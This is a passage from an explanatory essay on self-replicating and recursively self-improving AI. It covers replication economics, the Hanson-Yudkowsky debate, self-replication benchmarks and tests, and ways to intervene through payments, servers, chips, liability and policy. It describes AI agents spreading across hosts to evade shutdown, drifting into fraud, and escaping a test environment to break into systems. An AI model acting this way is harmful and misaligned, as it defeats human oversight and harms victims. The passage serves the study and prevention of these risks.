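to copy itself, and the population doubles every *g* seconds for as long as supplies last. That is exponential growth at a constant rate, so each generation takes exactly as long as the last.

Giving the machine a second arm doesn't help if it also doubles the number of operations needed to build it, because *n* and *s* then rise together. Specialisation can help, because an assembly line with many simple stations that each do one job quickly can raise *na* by more than it raises *s*.

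Hall works out two extreme cases, both imaginary machines that build with individual atoms. The simple one is a single robot arm that follows broadcast instructions. It needs 10¹¹ steps to copy itself and takes a million steps a second, so a generation lasts about 28 hours. The complex one has around a hundred specialised assembly lines and contains 200,000 times as many atoms, yet it copies itself in two milliseconds. To reach the same useful output, the simple machine needs 60 generations, or 69 days, and the complex one needs 17 generations, or 34 milliseconds.

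Nobody can build the complex machine by hand, so Hall suggests working up to it through a series of designs. Each is 5.8 times as complex as the previous one but copies itself twice as fast. Every design runs for two generations and then builds one machine of the next design. The first stage takes about 100 hours, the next 50 and the next 25, so the whole series takes at most about 200 hours, however many designs it contains. Hall calls this "Zeno's Factory", after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about endless series of shrinking steps.

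Physical limits on materials, energy and instructions would eventually stop the series, but Hall expects the designs to run out well before that. The designs all have to be ready almost at once, so the series would really take as long as it takes to design them. Design therefore sets the pace here, whereas in the chip example design became quick and manufacture was the slower step. A very fast chain of successors would need both design and manufacture to keep getting faster.

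Hall's machines don't exist, and the two cases are deliberately opposite extremes. At five weeks per copy, the proposed Autofac would go through about ten generations in a year, so one shed could in theory become about a thousand if people kept delivering the parts it can't make.

The fixed server's generation time depends mostly on money. In the example at the start, a computer with a surplus of $10 a month took five years to pay for another. If better software doubled its income from $60 to $120, the surplus would rise to $70 and the wait would fall to less than nine months. A modest improvement can therefore greatly shorten the wait when the machine was barely covering its costs. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same process in AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

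### Could one project outgrow its suppliers?

If these loops can accelerate, a single project might get far ahead of everyone else, or the whole economy might speed up together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors to fund a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Then it plans to emerge and "basically 'take over the world.'" Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

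The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools, and then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Yet these tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

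Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective. It also needs thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use tools. He added that rivals can copy what leaks out, and that when firms buy from one another, a winner's success also enriches its suppliers. This makes it harder for a small, secretive team to get far ahead.

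Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A computer mouse helps a programmer edit text without changing the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design also changes the system that does the designing.

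The difference is real, but the evidence so far suggests that its effect is modest. The Darwin Gödel Machine made the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, yet only about a third of its gain on SWE-bench depended on recursion. A more capable system that could also retrain its own weights might benefit much more from recursion.

Hanson's case is strongest where a project needs things from outside. A company with enough computers could run the software loop in near isolation for as long as it could pay for electricity, but it couldn't do the same with chips or factories. Like UberTool, today's leading AI companies use their best models on their own research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents and similar work grew 100-fold in six months. But these companies also sell access to their models and raise money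 from investors, and they spend much of that money on chips that other firms make.

A project could also improve quickly at some of the tasks it depends on but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that improve algorithms from broad abilities that are useful across the economy. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, so AI might get extraordinarily good at speeding up code while improving much more slowly at negotiating contracts or running a factory. The project would then have excellent software but still have to wait for its suppliers. The narrow gains might not last either. If two necessary parts of a program each use half of its computing power, reducing one part's use to zero only doubles the program's efficiency.

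Yudkowsky later reframed the question as how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. He called this an open problem and distinguished intelligence explosions inside one project from those spread across many. The estimates of *r* don't show which kind is more likely, because they measure progress across whole fields or at several companies.

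The fixed server would be in a weaker position than UberTool, because companies with thousands of times as many computers are looking for the same improvements. If the returns are high enough for the server to accelerate, they are high enough for those companies to accelerate too. To get ahead, the server would have to make a discovery the companies had missed and use it before anyone else found it.

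## What dangers would follow, and where could people intervene?

A single program that pays for its own server is not much of a danger, because the hosting company can switch the server off. The danger grows if such programs multiply without an owner, if AI companies run the loop faster than anyone can check the results, or if machines take over the physical work as well. Each of these dangers depends on different steps of the loop.

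| Danger | Steps it requires | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pay their own way and have no owner | Earn and pay, transfer the program, repeat | A reliable profit, and copying that works from start to finish outside a test |
| AI development too fast to oversee | Design, check the result, repeat | AI that sets its own research goals and judges the results |
| Industry that no longer needs people | All seven, for every supplier as well | Factories, mines and power stations that run and repair themselves |

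Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a population of mediocre programs that do freelance work wouldn't need to discover anything about AI, and a company could automate all of its research with models that own nothing.

### Programs without an owner

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At Level 1, an agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor pays for it. At Level 2, it covers its own costs but runs on one host, which can stop it by closing an account. At Level 3, it runs as several copies on different hosts, so no single company can easily shut it down. At Level 4, it also changes its own code as prices, rules and customers change, so it could carry on even if its developer lost interest.

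From Level 3 onwards, the population survives only if new copies appear faster than hosts remove old ones:

*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown).

Suppose that each copy produces another every 50 days on average. If hosts shut down copies after 40 days on average, the population halves about every 139 days. If they take 60 days, it doubles about every 208 days. Hosts can therefore make the population die out without catching every copy or catching any of them quickly. Copies that go bankrupt also reduce the population.

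Qu and colleagues worry that a program seeking steady income may find spam or fraud more profitable than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. It could also hire people to do illegal jobs. They think training a model to respect the law would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out. Victims might have nobody to sue for compensation.

### Why the developer's wishes might not last

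Natural selection occurs when copies vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and the variations affect how many offspring a copy has. The variety that spreads fastest then becomes more common, whatever its designer wanted and even if no program has a goal of reproducing.

Suppose that a developer tells every program to refund unhappy customers, and that the population grows by 10% a month. One program in 100 has lost this instruction. It keeps the money, can afford copies sooner, and its line grows by 20% a month. After *t* months, the ratio of programs that keep the money to programs that refund it is

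(1/99) × (1.20/1.10)^*t*.

The ratio passes 1 after 53 months, when most of the programs don't give refunds. Retraining can make a successor's goals drift, but here the mix of programs has changed without any program changing its goal.

There is some evidence for each condition. In EternalSeedBox's simulation, servers inherited slightly different levels of caution, and the less cautious ones produced more child servers. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test in which copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read notes left by earlier copies. By the fifth generation, their success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. The test shows inheritance and improvement, but selection would also require the better copies to leave more descendants than the others.

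A developer could try to remove the variation by preventing the program from editing itself. Computers can copy a file exactly and check the result, so such a program need not evolve. But it also couldn't adapt when a supplier changed its website or a customer wanted something new. The self-editing that would keep a program in business for years also supplies the variation that selection works on.

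Enforcement also affects which kinds of programs survive. If hosts shut down only the programs that attract complaints, the survivors will be those that attract few, either because they are honest or because their victims don't notice.

### How well can models copy themselves?

*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests for the abilities an AI model would need to copy itself. It has 20 evaluations, containing 86 tasks, in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The tests run in a closed environment, with outside services simulated where possible.

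In the first round, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task has a 52% chance of passing it.

Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They did better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running.

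A real program would need to complete all of these steps in sequence. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages and only one attempt, it would finish 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the time. Its chances would be higher if it could retry and lower if it faced real security. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. At the time of the report, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

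Newer tests have come closer to the whole sequence. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether models could copy themselves between consumer devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in a simplified test that left out some security steps. Anthropic projected that small models would do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

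Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* quotes two of the researchers: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Anthropic expected one to spread slowly at first, doubling roughly once a day. The fastest computer worms have doubled in seconds, but even at that daily rate, one copy would become about a thousand in ten days. A program that takes over other people's devices doesn't need to rent computers, so the break-even condition doesn't protect against it. Anthropic advised securing devices better, monitoring networks for unusual traffic and isolating infected machines.

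Security experts have been more relaxed about similar tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares some of the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that a company with even moderate monitoring would be much harder to get through. O'Reilly adds that moving 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The size objection is weaker for the small models Anthropic tested.

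### Would they be any good at business?

A program without an owner would have to compete with ordinary businesses that use the same language models. Those businesses can sign contracts, borrow money, buy computing in bulk and ask a person for help when an agent gets stuck. Suppose such a business can translate a document for $10, while the ownerless program, which pays retail prices, needs $11. If competition pushes the price down to $10, the program will lose a dollar on every document, and its line will die out however well it can copy itself.

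The program's one advantage is that it doesn't have to pay an owner. If the business wants more than $1 of profit per document, the program can undercut it.

Qu and colleagues accept that high costs partly explain why no fully independent agents exist yet. But they argue that costs are falling, and that an agent needs only one profitable niche, or enough savings from a few good periods to cover the rest. They also argue that even a small number of agents could matter, as the first botnets (networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely) did.

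Even in crime, supervised agents would probably outcompete ownerless programs, because a criminal who supervises a group of agents can correct their mistakes. Ownerless programs have their best chance there, since honest businesses don't compete and the right to sue is of little use. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also consider criminals who use AI agents a bigger concern than AI getting out of control on its own.

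Developers also have a reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all copies share a wallet with their developer, and another in which each copy has its own wallet but pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents because developers can profit from them. If so, a court could hold the developers responsible for the early populations.

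### When there is no time to check

An AI company already has money, computers and staff, so its models don't have to earn anything for the development loop to speed up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model may arrive sooner and leave less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build the next one. If safety testing takes four weeks, it takes up a sixth of the interval when new models arrive every 24 weeks but two-thirds when they arrive every six weeks, and the company is under much more pressure to cut it short.

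Faults could also pass from one generation to the next. Sarma and colleagues already consider AI systems that do research inside companies a security problem, because these systems can access sensitive code, data and models just as trusted employees can. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. In von Neumann's terms, the attacker would change the description, and later machines would inherit the change.

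People still make most of the large decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, but rarely do high-level planning. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. It paused some training after its agents got out of a test environment and broke into other systems earlier in the year.

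Experts disagree about how alarming this is. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says people have for years used each generation of models to help write the next, and that attempts to let models improve AI by themselves have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps and says pursuing them is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

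Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that fear of recursion could lead governments to restrict ordinary uses of AI in AI research. But the essay also opposes letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, and supports laws to prevent this. Both camps therefore oppose the same outcome, and agree more than their language suggests. They disagree about how much companies' present use of AI moves them towards that outcome. A person who approves every experiment without time to read the results provides little oversight, even though the records show a human decision each time.

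### An industry that could carry on alone

Butler thought machines would be kind to people for as long as the machines needed them. If machines could supply and repair themselves, people would lose this protection and could no longer stop the machines by refusing to work. This could happen without anybody choosing it, since each factory might replace its technicians simply to save money.

This danger is much further off than the other two. Robots still have trouble with cables, people install nearly all the equipment in data centres, and nobody has built a factory that can make all of its own parts. One could measure progress by how long the machines would keep working if everybody stayed at home. A server might run for months, but only if the power stations kept going, and those need fuel, operators and repairs. The measure should therefore cover the whole chain of suppliers. A company could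 automate 99% of its jobs and still stop within days if the last 1% were essential.

### Payments, servers and power

A payment service can stop an ownerless program before it buys anything. Banks check their customers' identities, and every model in AISI's first round of tests failed a simulated identity check, although AISI expected later models to do much better. A program can avoid these checks by using cryptocurrency and buying from companies that accept it. The checks also don't catch a program whose human owner opened the account and then stopped supervising it.

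Companies that rent out servers could look for unusual patterns of automated orders, as Qu and colleagues suggest, or make fully automated sign-ups slower or more expensive. But these measures would inconvenience many legitimate businesses that also order servers automatically. Copies could also run in countries with different rules. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control would make independent agents rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

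If an agent copies only its scaffold, the company that runs its language model may be the best place to intervene, because closing one account can stop every copy that uses that account. This doesn't work if the agent uses a model whose weights anyone can download. AISI's late-2025 report put such models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so companies may control access to a given level of ability for less than a year.

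Advanced chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Governments can restrict who buys them, but *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, finds that export controls can delay the spread of AI but not contain it permanently. Controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same. They work best on buyers for whom the technology is barely worth its price, since a small extra cost can stop them from buying. Export controls would also do little about a program that runs on ordinary computers or a company that already has its chips.

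Cutting off electricity is useful for stopping a large system whose location is known. A utility can disconnect a data centre that trains frontier models, but an ordinary server may draw only a few hundred watts, less than a toaster, so the power company would have no reason to notice it. Cutting power to a whole data centre would also stop work for thousands of unrelated customers, so it is better as an emergency measure than as routine control.

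Legal liability gives people a reason to act before harm occurs. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The same approach might work for an agent with a known developer. It becomes harder if the agent has changed its code over many generations, because a court would have to trace the harm back to something the developer did. Liability also won't deter somebody who releases an agent anonymously. Qu and colleagues mention requiring a bond, money set aside in advance to pay for damage, but this is only a partial remedy because the people who post bonds are likely to be the careful ones.

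### The line that Anthropic drew

AI companies have also made promises about their own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Rodriguez explains as making two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. These commitments do not include stopping the research.

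Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic already meets it.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends partly on the baseline. It now makes 1.9 years of progress in a year, measured by its own past pace, which puts it practically at the threshold. But it might now make 1.2 years of progress in a year without AI, and its present pace is only about 1.6 times that, which is still some way short.

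A company that sets its own threshold also decides how to measure it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Even after METR's later investigation, outsiders can't check most of the evidence. One company's promise also doesn't bind competitors that haven't made it.

### What governments could require

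In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* described American AI policy as relying mostly on faith in the companies. There were no safety or security standards for frontier models, and no specific legal limits on what companies could do with systems produced by self-improvement. The author opposed imposing such standards at that point, doubting that policymakers could design good ones.

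CSET notes that some early laws now require AI companies to publish safety information, but don't focus on how much research AI does. OpenAI has called for a duty to disclose progress towards recursive self-improvement, which a law would first have to define. Some companies count any help from AI in improving a model, but under that definition every leading company would have to report the same thing. Others count only a process that runs without people, in which case no company would have to report anything until it was too late to prepare.

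The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed a broader plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds at which automated research would probably pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The plan also includes ways for rivals to verify each other's compliance. The institute's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

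Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing companies down would do more good than harm. They chose measures that should be cheap or useful even if automated research is less dangerous than people fear, and they want to avoid blunt responses such as broad bans on new data centres. Their thresholds would miss a company that concealed its progress, and they don't address a small program that pays for its own servers and does no AI research.

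RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded that comprehensive US federal action was unlikely in the near term. For the study, 24 American specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in early 2025. They were not very optimistic about most of them, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. They answered more than a year before Anthropic reported that Claude was leading a quarter of its research, so they might rate some of the measures differently now.
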